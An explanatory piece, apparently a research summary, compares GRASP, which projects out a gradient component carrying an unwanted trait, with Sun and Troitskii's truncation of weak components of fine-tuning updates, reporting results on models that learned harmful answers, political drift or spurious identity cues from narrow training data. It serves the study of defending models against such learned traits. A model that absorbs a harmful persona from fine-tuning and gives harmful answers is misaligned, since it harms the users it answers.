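Orthogonal gradient descent removes the component of a training step that would damage valid behaviour. GRASP uses the same kind of projection to remove the component that would teach the model the unwanted trait. Because the model's existing use of that component stays fixed, GRASP can prevent new reliance on a cue but cannot correct reliance that was already there.

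GRASP eliminated the harmful answers to unrelated questions in a coding model with 32 billion parameters, and kept 98 per cent of the performance gained on the coding task. It cut such answers to about a fifth in a smaller model trained on bad medical advice. It also more than halved the political drift of a model trained on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts.

The method depends on the unwanted trait being consistent across examples and less probable under the pre-trained model than the task behaviour. Otherwise the strongest component may represent the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore suggest inspecting the component before blocking it.

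Sun and Troitskii instead looked for the cue in the weaker components of fine-tuning's weight change, which they discarded without retraining. They tested this truncation on three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, measuring the gap in accuracy between examples where the cue helps and examples where it misleads.

Sun and Troitskii's abstract reports a fivefold reduction in the gap on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of identity groups correlate with toxic labels, with accuracy falling by less than 2 percentage points. In the detailed results, which cover three models and four datasets, the gap shrank by 23 to 68 per cent under the same limit on accuracy loss, and 68 per cent is only about a threefold reduction. They also chose how many components to keep by comparing the resulting gaps, so someone without labels for the cue could apply the truncation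 but would not know how many to keep.

The two methods are compatible if a cue's position in the update depends on how consistent the cue is in the training data. Every example in Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' code data carried the persona, so it could dominate the update. The cues in CivilComments are less consistent, and the update may encode them more weakly than the task. Using the wrong method could be harmful, since truncating the update from the code data would keep the persona and discard part of the task.

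Sun and Troitskii tested a perfect cue by adding a marker to every negative film review and to no positive one. Fine-tuning on these reviews lowered accuracy on balanced test data from about 87 to 51 per cent. Truncation reduced reliance on the marker only by returning the model to its state before fine-tuning. This helped because the original model could already judge reviews, but it would not help a model that had to learn the task from the marked data.

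These results provide little evidence about later training. Sun and Troitskii evaluated the truncated models without any further training, and the GRASP figures above are for models after the run in which GRASP blocked the unwanted component. Training a truncated model again on the same comments could bring the deleted components back. GRASP's directions are easy to pass on because they are just two vectors for each weight matrix. But they correspond to the trait in one dataset, and a later dataset from another source may introduce a different trait.
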